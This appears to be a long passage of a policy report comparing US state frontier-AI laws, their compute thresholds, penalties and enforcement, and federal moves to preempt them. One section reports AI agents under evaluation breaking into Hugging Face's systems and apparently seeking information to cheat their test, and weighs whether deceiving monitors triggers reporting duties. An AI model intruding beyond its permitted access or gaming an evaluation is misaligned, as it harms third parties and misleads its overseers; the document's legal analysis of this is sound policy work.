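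B might be a frontier developer in all three cases if a court counted the compute from the original training run as B's. The phrase "subsequent fine-tuning" partly supports that reading, but the words about what "the person" has used count against it. A court would probably reject the use of subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. The second case is more realistic, because reinforcement learning on that scale is now worth paying for and strong open-weight models are free. California dropped SB 1047's separate test for companies that fine-tune a covered model, and New York and Illinois then copied California's definitions.

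### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models would exceed the American and European thresholds. They first projected the world's total computing for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

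Next they divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when nearly all of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assumed that the largest training run would take between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training compute. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in parentheses. The intervals come from repeating the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

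| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the check is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. It also could not cover the 10^26 threshold, which no model had reached by then. The database they used leaves out obscure models, so their medians are more likely to be too low than too high, especially far behind the frontier.

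A month later, a second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but they use the same database, so one does not independently confirm the other. Both also predate GPT-5. If other laboratories moved their computing from large training runs to experiments and reasoning methods, the true figure for 2026 could be near the low end. Epoch's list from mid-2025 is too early to show whether it is.

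These forecasts count models, but the states regulate developers. Two dozen frontier models might come from ten companies, some of them foreign. The paperwork could still grow faster than the forecasts suggest, because the state laws require a new transparency report for each substantially modified version of a model, whereas Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it as one. The revenue test limits how many more developers will face the heavier duties. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, the training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $16 million by the end of 2028. Many more companies could afford one, but most of them would have too little revenue to count as large developers.

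### Which companies the laws cover

No state has published a list of covered companies, so outsiders have to estimate which ones qualify. The table uses mid-2025 evidence about the companies' models, mostly from Epoch's list, and applies California's test for the heavier duties.

| Company | Evidence on training compute | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3: 4.6 × 10^26, high-precision | Yes |
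| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 | Very likely |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: from 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, depending on the estimate | Very likely |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: probably above 10^25, no figure | Very likely |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25, preliminary | Uncertain |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B: 1.8 × 10^25 | Not on this model |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | Not on this model |
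| Aramco | Metabrain: 1.1 × 10^25 | Not on this model |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot AI | R1-0528 and Kimi K2: about 3 × 10^24 each | Not on these models |

xAI is the clearest case, because its estimate is more than four times the threshold, and it shares an owner with SpaceX, whose revenue counts toward the $500 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have enough revenue, and each has had ample time and hardware since mid-2025 to train something larger. Meta has far more revenue than the test requires, but the public estimates for its Llama models are below the threshold, so its status depends on newer models. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, shows why revenue cannot work alone. It is among the richest companies in the world, and its model used about a ninth of the computing that California requires, though slightly more than the EU's threshold. Companies that only buy access to other firms'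 models, however large they are, have no frontier model of their own and are clearly outside.

The bottom four rows could change with a single training run, which outsiders may not hear about for months.

An outsider can estimate whether a company's training run crosses the threshold by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 50,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations if they run for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed. If the true share is below 26 percent, the total falls below the threshold of 10^26. Hardware estimates can therefore settle clear cases such as Grok-3, but not close ones.

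When a company discloses neither its hardware nor its data, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose training compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an average error that large, an estimate between about 4.5 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 gives a regulator little basis for deciding which side of the 10^26 threshold a model is on. Epoch does not apply the method to reasoning models, which now matter most.

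Developers and cloud providers have better evidence in their records. An attorney general can demand these records in an investigation, but no state requires cloud providers to keep them or disclose them voluntarily, since SB 1047's customer checks never became law. New York's public list of registered developers will help from January 2027. Revenue is easy to check for publicly traded companies but harder for private ones, whose figures become public mostly through leaks and announcements.

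### Regulating companies instead of models

If a compute threshold identifies companies better than it identifies models, a statute could define the covered companies directly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Ball, who co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office, had already argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less computing power, which makes the thresholds obsolete sooner. That incentive is probably weak under SB 53, because the law's paperwork is cheap compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, and developers already have strong reasons to save on computing.

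GPT-5 is the best example in support of the company-based approach. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than the previous flagship model. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, which no operations threshold counts. A law that covered any company spending more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would have applied to OpenAI throughout. Several of the dangers that the state laws address also have more to do with the company than with a particular model, since poor security, weak internal oversight and pressure to release early affect everything a laboratory builds.

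California's law is already partly company-based, because it requires one framework from each large developer and measures the developer's revenue. According to the Assembly committee's staff, it was more company-based before the legislature excluded models below the compute threshold.

Replacing the compute test altogether is open to serious objections. A spending test, like a compute threshold, would miss a small company that trained one dangerous model cheaply. It would also cover a retailer that spends heavily on product recommendations, unless the law defined frontier research, which would again require lawmakers to describe models. Accountants have more freedom in classifying research costs than engineers have in counting operations, and a cloud provider could not confirm the reported total. A company-based law would also still have to state which models need a public report, because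 nobody would benefit from a report on every small experiment.

A combined test would avoid most of these problems. The law would cover any company that trains a frontier model or spends more than a set amount on developing general-purpose models, and the company's duties would apply to its most capable models, whatever their training compute. This would close the gap that GPT-5 exposed, but it would not address efficient open-weight models from small or foreign developers. Those would need a test based on capability, like the EU's second route.

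### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review three definitions every year, with its first report to the legislature due by 1 January 2027. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also align the definitions with any in federal law or regulation, to the extent that this fits the purposes of the act.

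The instruction to follow the frontier favors raising the threshold, because a model trained with 10^26 operations will fall behind the leaders as training runs grow. The efficiency problem is a reason to lower it, since models behind the frontier will become capable of things that only the leaders can do now. The act requires the department to take technological developments and scientific literature into account, so the department could discuss the efficiency problem, but none of the three definitions is based on danger itself.

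A threshold that moves with the largest model would fit the instruction best. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, and found that it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. In 2025, with Grok-3 as the largest model, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 operations. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0 × 10^25) would both have exceeded it.

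Such a threshold conflicts with another part of the department's instructions, which favors definitions that let a developer know its status before training. A developer does not know how large its rivals' training runs are. Kumar and Manning's version partly solves this by having the regulator base the threshold on the largest model at the start of a set period, such as three months, and keep it fixed until the period ends. Hooker's percentile would be harder to use, because nobody can calculate it until the year's models have been released. Even a threshold set quarterly would require a state agency with the power to set it, and SB 53 gives the department only the power to recommend.

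New York and Illinois have also written 10^26 into their statutes. If California's legislature adopted a different figure, a developer could be covered in California but not in the other two states, or the reverse, until their legislatures adopted the new figure too.

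## Duties, penalties and enforcement compared

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies a frontier law covers. The duties and penalties for those companies changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026. Legislators kept most of the early bills' paperwork requirements but dropped the bans on unsafe release. They also cut the maximum penalties for a very large developer to a tenth or less of what SB 1047 and New York's first bill would have allowed.

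### The laws and bills side by side

The table covers the duties of the largest developers. Smaller frontier developers have fewer.

| | SB 1047 | New York, June 2025 text | California's SB 53 | New York from 2027 | Illinois's SB 315 | Utah's HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Vetoed | Replaced | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Died in the House |
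| Before training | Security, shutdown ability, safety protocol | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Before release | Risk assessment, safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Safety protocol, safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Summaries of risk assessments |
| During internal use | Same rules as for release | Same rules as for release | Risk summaries to the state, normally quarterly | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
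| Incident report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | None |
| Filing | Yearly statement of compliance | Redacted safety protocol | No registration | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year | No registration |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Attorney General; emergency agency for registration | Attorney General |
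| Maximum civil penalty | 10%, then 30%, of the computing cost of training | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction for the state | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Private suits | Employees, for injunctions | None | Safety staff, over retaliation | None | None | Employees, over retaliation |

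SB 53 does not require a company to complete a test or submit a document before a training run begins. But a company can become a large frontier developer on the day it starts a run, and it must then have a published framework. In Illinois, the framework duty does not start until 2028.

Besides the audit, Illinois requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which California and New York do not. The purpose, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text, is "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect every developer's claims automatically and compare them across models.

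The lack of injunctions in the frontier laws may matter less than it appears from the table. California's unfair competition law lets courts stop unlawful business practices, and a New York statute lets the Attorney General seek a court order against businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently. A breach of a frontier law would presumably qualify, since both acts preserve remedies under other laws. A judge could then order a company to publish a missing report or follow its framework. But the frontier law itself would give the judge no ground to stop a release that was consistent with the company's own commitments.

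### Proving danger and proving a broken promise

SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 text prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The enacted laws instead mostly enforce rules that developers write themselves. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying and says the state gave up safety and liability provisions.

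The change also alters what an attorney general has to prove. To enforce a ban on unreasonable risk, the office would have to show how likely a model was to help cause a disaster that had not happened. The company would call its own experts, and there is no agreed test to settle the dispute. To enforce a framework, the office compares what the company wrote with what it did. If the company promised an outside test before every release and then released a model without one, the office can already prove most of its case.

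The newer laws are easier to enforce against a company that has made precise commitments and much harder against one that has not.

### What one large developer could owe

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that spends $500 million on computing for one training run could therefore be fined up to $600 million.

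| Law or bill | First violation | Later violation | First violation as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $50 million | $150 million | 0.25% |
| New York, June 2025 text | $10 million | $30 million | 0.05% |
| New York from 2027; Illinois | $1 million | $3 million | 0.005% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | No separate figure | 3% |

The company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, a tenth of the company's revenue, delaying its release by a month for a promised safety test would cost about $167 million in sales. Skipping the test would cost at most $1 million in California if the court found a single violation, so a company that considered only the penalty would skip it.

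The figure for SB 1047 somewhat overstates the bill's severity, because the percentage penalty required actual harm or an imminent threat. A developer that only failed to publish its protocol would not have owed it, but the same failure can bring a $1 million penalty under SB 53. If harm followed, the Attorney General could have added damages and the state's legal fees to the $50 million, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

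A smaller penalty that a state can collect may also deter as much as a larger one that it probably cannot. If the Attorney General had only a 2 percent chance of winning a $50 million penalty, the company's expected cost would be $1 million, the same as for a certain $1 million penalty under SB 53. Cases about unreasonable risk would have been hard to win, but the chance of winning would probably have been higher than 2 percent.

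### How courts might count violations

All these maximums apply per violation, so the total penalty depends on what counts as a single violation. None of the three enacted laws specifies this, and the answer may differ between duties. For example, a framework that omits six required subjects is still one noncompliant document, while a false claim that an executive repeats in ten interviews could be ten statements.

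One bad decision can also break several rules. Suppose the developer skips the promised test, says publicly that it followed its framework, and publishes a transparency report without the required summary of its assessments. An attorney general could allege a breach of the framework, a false statement and a defective document. The maximum penalty would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, where one violation would carry $1 million and the other two $3 million each. From 2028, Illinois's maximum would also be $7 million, and the three states together could seek $17 million. The company would reply that it made one decision and so committed one violation in each state, which would reduce the total to $3 million.

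Continuing breaches widen the difference. If a court counted each day as a separate violation, a company that ignored a security rule in its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million in California and $88 million in New York. Penalties would reach the EU's $600 million after about 200 violations in New York or 600 in California.

The $3 million tier in New York and Illinois applies to "subsequent" violations, which could mean any later violation or only one that occurs after a court has found a first violation. On the narrower reading, the tier would not apply in the first case against a company, however many rules it had broken, and New York's figure for the 30 days would fall to $30 million.

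The New York State Senate's text also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. That argument could reduce a penalty based on severity, but it would not help much against a charge of failing to file a report.

### Negligence suits, discovery and reputation

The frontier laws leave existing claims in place, so developers can face private lawsuits as well as civil penalties. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a wrongful-death suit in California over alleged design flaws in OpenAI's GPT-4o. States can also sue under older laws. Florida has no frontier law, but on 1 June 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly launching ChatGPT through deceptive practices and disregarding safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

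A negligence suit can lead to an award far above $1 million, because damages depend on the size of the injury. The frontier laws may help plaintiffs indirectly, because a published framework records which precautions the company considered appropriate, and a plaintiff can show a jury that the company did not take them. Breaking a company rule does not prove negligence, however, and the plaintiff must still show that the breach caused the injury. A vague framework gives plaintiffs less evidence, so private suits add to companies' incentive to write one.

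In discovery, each side of a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. This can expose internal test results and warnings that a transparency report only summarizes. SB 53 adds to the material available by requiring developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. Many companies probably worry more about executives' messages appearing in court than about the civil penalty.

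These pressures work best for harms that have already happened to identifiable people. Nobody can recover damages for a disaster that a careless developer avoided by luck. If a model contributed to $100 billion in damage, the developer in the example could not pay, so the threat of a suit would not make it consider the full loss beforehand.

Customers and investors can read a developer's published framework and, from 2027, check New York's list of registered developers, but the states keep incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use confidential. A company's reputation may therefore suffer more from a critical article about its published promises than from a serious incident that it reports properly to the state.

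### SB 53's first eleven months

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them. In the findings of *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the legislature described the practice as an industry standard among the major companies, though an inconsistent one. The existence of these frameworks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed what companies do. The law's main effect was to add penalties for breaking promises that had been voluntary.

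OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on 27 May 2026, the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Crowell & Moring calls it voluntary but says OpenAI designed it to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. California's requirement that large frontier developers publish a framework had been in effect for almost five months by then.

In the most prominent allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was apparently about what OpenAI's own safety rules meant. The group argued that if those rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI said it was confident that it had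 complied, according to a repost of the article, *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California's new AI law* (2026).

The group made its allegation publicly, but whether it also filed a formal complaint is unconfirmed. A complaint would not have obliged the state to act. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but it has no procedure for complaints that a developer violated its own framework. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. An investigation was only a possibility at that point, and it is unclear whether the office later opened one or has used the act against any developer. Investigations often stay confidential until they end in a settlement or a lawsuit.

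The episode shows how a dispute over a rule the company wrote itself might go. If the rule has two reasonable readings, the company will say it followed one of them. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects it against a charge of misleading the public, but not against a charge of failing to follow its framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. SB 53 has no rule on whether courts should read an unclear framework in the developer's favor.

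The public has no official count of incident reports for 2026 because California's annual summaries do not begin until 1 January 2027. From that date, the Attorney General must also summarize reports from safety staff. New York's first summary is due a year after California's, and Illinois's is due by 1 January 2029. If California received only one or two incident reports in its first year, the state may struggle to describe them without revealing which company filed them.

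Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. These choices include how much to put in the public summaries, whether to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, and which kind of violation to take to court first.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the definition of an incident

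In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the breach and that Wiener regards this as a mistake. The statute's text mostly supports Pho's account of its coverage, with one possible exception.

SB 53's reporting duty applies only if a frontier model was involved, and outsiders cannot confirm whether some OpenAI models qualify. If the agents ran on a model below the compute threshold, the law encouraged OpenAI to report the event but did not require it. If the model was above the threshold, OpenAI had to report the event only if it fit one of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

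**Access to model weights.** This category covers only intrusions that lead to death or bodily injury. It does not fit the intrusion at Hugging Face. An intruder there might reach the weights of other companies' models, but the developer's duty concerns its own frontier models, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) mentions no injuries. SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains a second, broader definition, which covers any foundation model and includes damage to property, but it only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not create a duty to report.

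The conduct comes close to qualifying as **harm from a catastrophic risk**, because the statute's list includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control, but it did not cause harm on the catastrophic scale. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized on a small scale, since this category says only "harm" and gives no figure. The argument is weak because the figures are part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

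**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and a court might well agree. But the statute again requires death or bodily injury, which a break-in to a company's computers will seldom cause.

Deception of the developer is the only category that arguably applies, and it requires no injury. The model must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Getting past a barrier is not necessarily deception. Agents that hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors would be a much clearer case. According to KTVU, OpenAI said its AI was looking for information it could use to cheat the evaluation. Cheating would mislead the developer about the model's abilities, but it is debatable whether a test score counts as "monitoring".

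OpenAI could also rely on the exception for evaluations, but it is narrow. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A test of some other ability would not qualify merely because the deception happened during it. The state would also have to show that the event demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised attack on a real company is good evidence of that, though OpenAI could answer that the agents had weaker safeguards than a released product would have.

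The outcome therefore depends mainly on the factual question of whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The public record also does not show whether OpenAI filed a report. It could have filed one as a precaution, and no one could obtain the report through California's public records law.

If the event did qualify, the 15-day deadline ran from the day OpenAI discovered it. A multistate letter of 4 August from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for a week, which would have postponed the deadline. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines also start only once the developer knows enough, so they would not have prevented this delay. Both states also copied California's four categories, so the same event in 2027 would raise the same doubts there.

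The bills that legislators abandoned would have covered it more easily. SB 1047, New York's June 2025 bill and Utah's HB 286 all made some losses of control reportable without an injury if the event showed an increased risk of disaster. The degree of risk could still have been disputed, but none of the three would have required proof of deception.

SB 1047 might also have allowed a large penalty. Its ban on risky use exempted reasonable evaluation, so running the test would not by itself have been unlawful. But the developer would still have had to take reasonable care, starting before training, to keep its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. In their letter, the attorneys general faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. If that failure breached the duty of care and damaged property, the penalty could have been 10 percent of the model's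 computing cost.

Under SB 53, a case could instead rest on OpenAI's framework, which must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI had promised to check that its test environments were isolated and did not, it broke the law whether or not the break-in was a critical safety incident. Without such a promise, this part of the law would not support a case.

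The incident changed the politics of AI regulation within weeks. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 24 August 2026). On 4 September, Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the three states' laws, called the agents' behavior "a warning shot", KTVU reports. They asked the leading companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development, but said the agreement should not replace government action.

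California then returned to the idea of setting standards itself. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Depending on how the legislature writes them, these standards could restore part of SB 1047, a rule that a developer cannot satisfy merely by keeping its own promises.

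## The Trump administration's measures against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress declined to bar the states from regulating AI. Newsom had signed SB 53 about ten weeks earlier, and Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later. The order assigns tasks to four federal agencies and to White House staff but does not repeal any state law. The agencies have finished few of their tasks.

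### What the order tells each agency to do

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It complains that state laws create up to 50 different regimes, which are hardest on start-ups, that some push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state's borders. Colorado's is the only state law it singles out.

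| Task | Deadline | Legal effect by itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | None until a court rules | Set up on 9 January; the department challenged Colorado's law, without a ruling |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | None, but other tasks depend on it | Still unpublished in June |
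| Commerce Department: deny listed states some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Could cost a state money; the state law stays in force | No guidance by 30 September |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a federal reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | None until the FCC adopts a valid rule | Not due until Commerce publishes its list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law preempts certain state laws | 11 March 2026 | Does not bind courts | Proposed on 1 July; still a proposal in late November |
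| White House staff: recommend legislation | None | None unless Congress acts | Published on 20 March |

Three of these tasks were due on 11 March. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the agencies had completed none of them. A White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months.

### The litigation task force and the Colorado case

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in an internal memo, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Its members come from the Justice Department's senior offices, its Civil Division and the office of the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court.

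The order directs the task force to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with the policy of minimal burden. But a judge cannot strike down a state law for conflicting with a president's policy, so the government needs a legal ground. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The preemption argument is hard to use against frontier AI laws because there is little federal regulation for them to conflict with. President Trump revoked an earlier order that directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs.

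The department's first known target was Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in May 2024. The law had no compute threshold. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or accept as a tenant, and required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". The executive order claimed that this requirement might force models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) replies that the law required protections against discrimination and did not expressly require companies to build in bias.

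Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over Colorado's law. The state replaced it before any judge ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

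Opponents of the Colorado law got several of its duties removed without winning in court. The suits may have hurried the legislature, though the timing alone does not prove it. The administration did not get a precedent to use against other states. But a ruling on the bias claim would have had little bearing on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because they do not regulate what a hiring tool recommends.

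It is unconfirmed whether the federal government has sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's review of the administration's preemption efforts, dated 29 November 2026, mentions the Colorado suits but none against those three laws. It also suggests that no court had yet ruled on the task force's arguments. Because the review is a short news article rather than a search of court records, it does not rule out a suit.

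The department now has a second AI task force with a different job. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that this group will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The order requires the Commerce Department's list to identify at least two kinds of law. One is any law that requires models to "alter their truthful outputs", a description aimed at Colorado. The other is any law that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The frontier laws are more exposed to this second description, since they consist largely of compulsory disclosure. (Whether such disclosure does violate the First Amendment is a separate question, taken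 up later.)

Listing a law would mainly affect the state's federal funding and would not invalidate the law. The funding comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. States first spend the money on building networks, and can use the remainder, known as non-deployment funds, for purposes such as job training and telehealth. The order would make states with listed laws ineligible for these non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

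The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, expected $21 billion to remain after it had approved every state's plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left. In September, six senators, including two Republicans, asked the Commerce Department to release its overdue guidance on how states may spend the remainder. That guidance must also specify which states lose money over their AI laws. The delay has therefore held up funds for every state, including states without a disputed AI law.

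The condition might not survive a challenge in court. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but said that such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. In 2012 it held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding to make them expand the program, because that was coercive. Congress wrote the conditions in both cases, but the Commerce Department added this one, so it must also show that the BEAD statute allows it to do so.

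The order seems to address the question of purpose in advance by directing Commerce to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks. This link is weak for a frontier law, because a laboratory's duty to publish its rules on biological weapons has no obvious effect on whether a contractor can lay fiber in rural California.

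The order also covers federal grants beyond broadband. It directs every agency to consider whether it may require a state with a conflicting AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant lasts. Such an agreement would come closer to displacing a state law than anything else in the order. If California signed one covering SB 53, its Attorney General would have to stop bringing penalty cases. Safety staff could still sue over retaliation, because they bring those suits themselves.

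Advocacy groups have already urged California to refuse $1.4 billion in broadband money because they feared that accepting it would lead to preemption of state regulations (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). That dispute concerned broadband rules, but California could face the same choice over SB 53 if Commerce puts the law on its list.

### A federal reporting standard from the FCC

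The order directs the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Of the tasks the order assigns, this one is closest in subject to the frontier laws. A valid standard could replace much of SB 53, including the transparency reports and the duty to report incidents.

However, Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, and training a model is neither. In September 2025, before the order, a commission notice of inquiry had raised the possibility of preempting state AI laws. A bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general, including those of the Republican states of Utah and Tennessee, replied on 17 December that the commission had no such authority, according to National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025). If the FCC claimed authority because people reach AI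 models over communications networks, the same argument would let it regulate online banks and almost any other business with a website.

Even a federal standard that does not preempt state law could matter in California, which may let developers follow a comparable federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own.

### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, sixteen weeks after the order's deadline. The statement relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* and National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* set out the reasoning, which runs as follows:

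1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, and so tell consumers, at least implicitly, that the systems aim for the best output they can produce.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs toward some other goal without disclosing it deceives them.
4. The company's motive does not matter, and the Act contains no exception for companies that were obeying a state law.
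5. A state law that pushes companies into such steering therefore conflicts with the Act.

The FTC concludes that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC (2026)). On this theory, a model's ordinary errors, often called hallucinations, do not count as deception because the company did not choose them.

Suppose a state required hiring software to rank applicants in a way that offset past discrimination. An employer who bought the software might assume the ranking reflected only the applicants' qualifications. The FTC could treat the sale as deceptive if the seller didn't mention the adjustment, but disclosing it in the product description would let the employer know what the ranking meant.

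That remedy weakens the preemption claim. The FTC accepts that a company can change what consumers expect, and a company that discloses its adjustments could normally comply with both the federal and the state law. The theory would be strongest against a state law that also forbade the disclosure.

Before the statement appeared, Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, noted more broadly in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that Section 5 does not mention preemption and does not take over the whole field of consumer protection, where every state has its own laws. Preemption could then rest only on a conflict between state and federal law, and courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless its purpose was clear. Section 5 is too general to show such a purpose. Jung argues that the FTC would need to issue a specific rule, which takes much longer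 than a policy statement. Moriarty goes further and says that the proposed statement does not seriously argue for preemption. In his reading, it mostly sets out an aggressive theory for regulating AI companies under federal law, which is odd because the order was meant to reduce their burdens.

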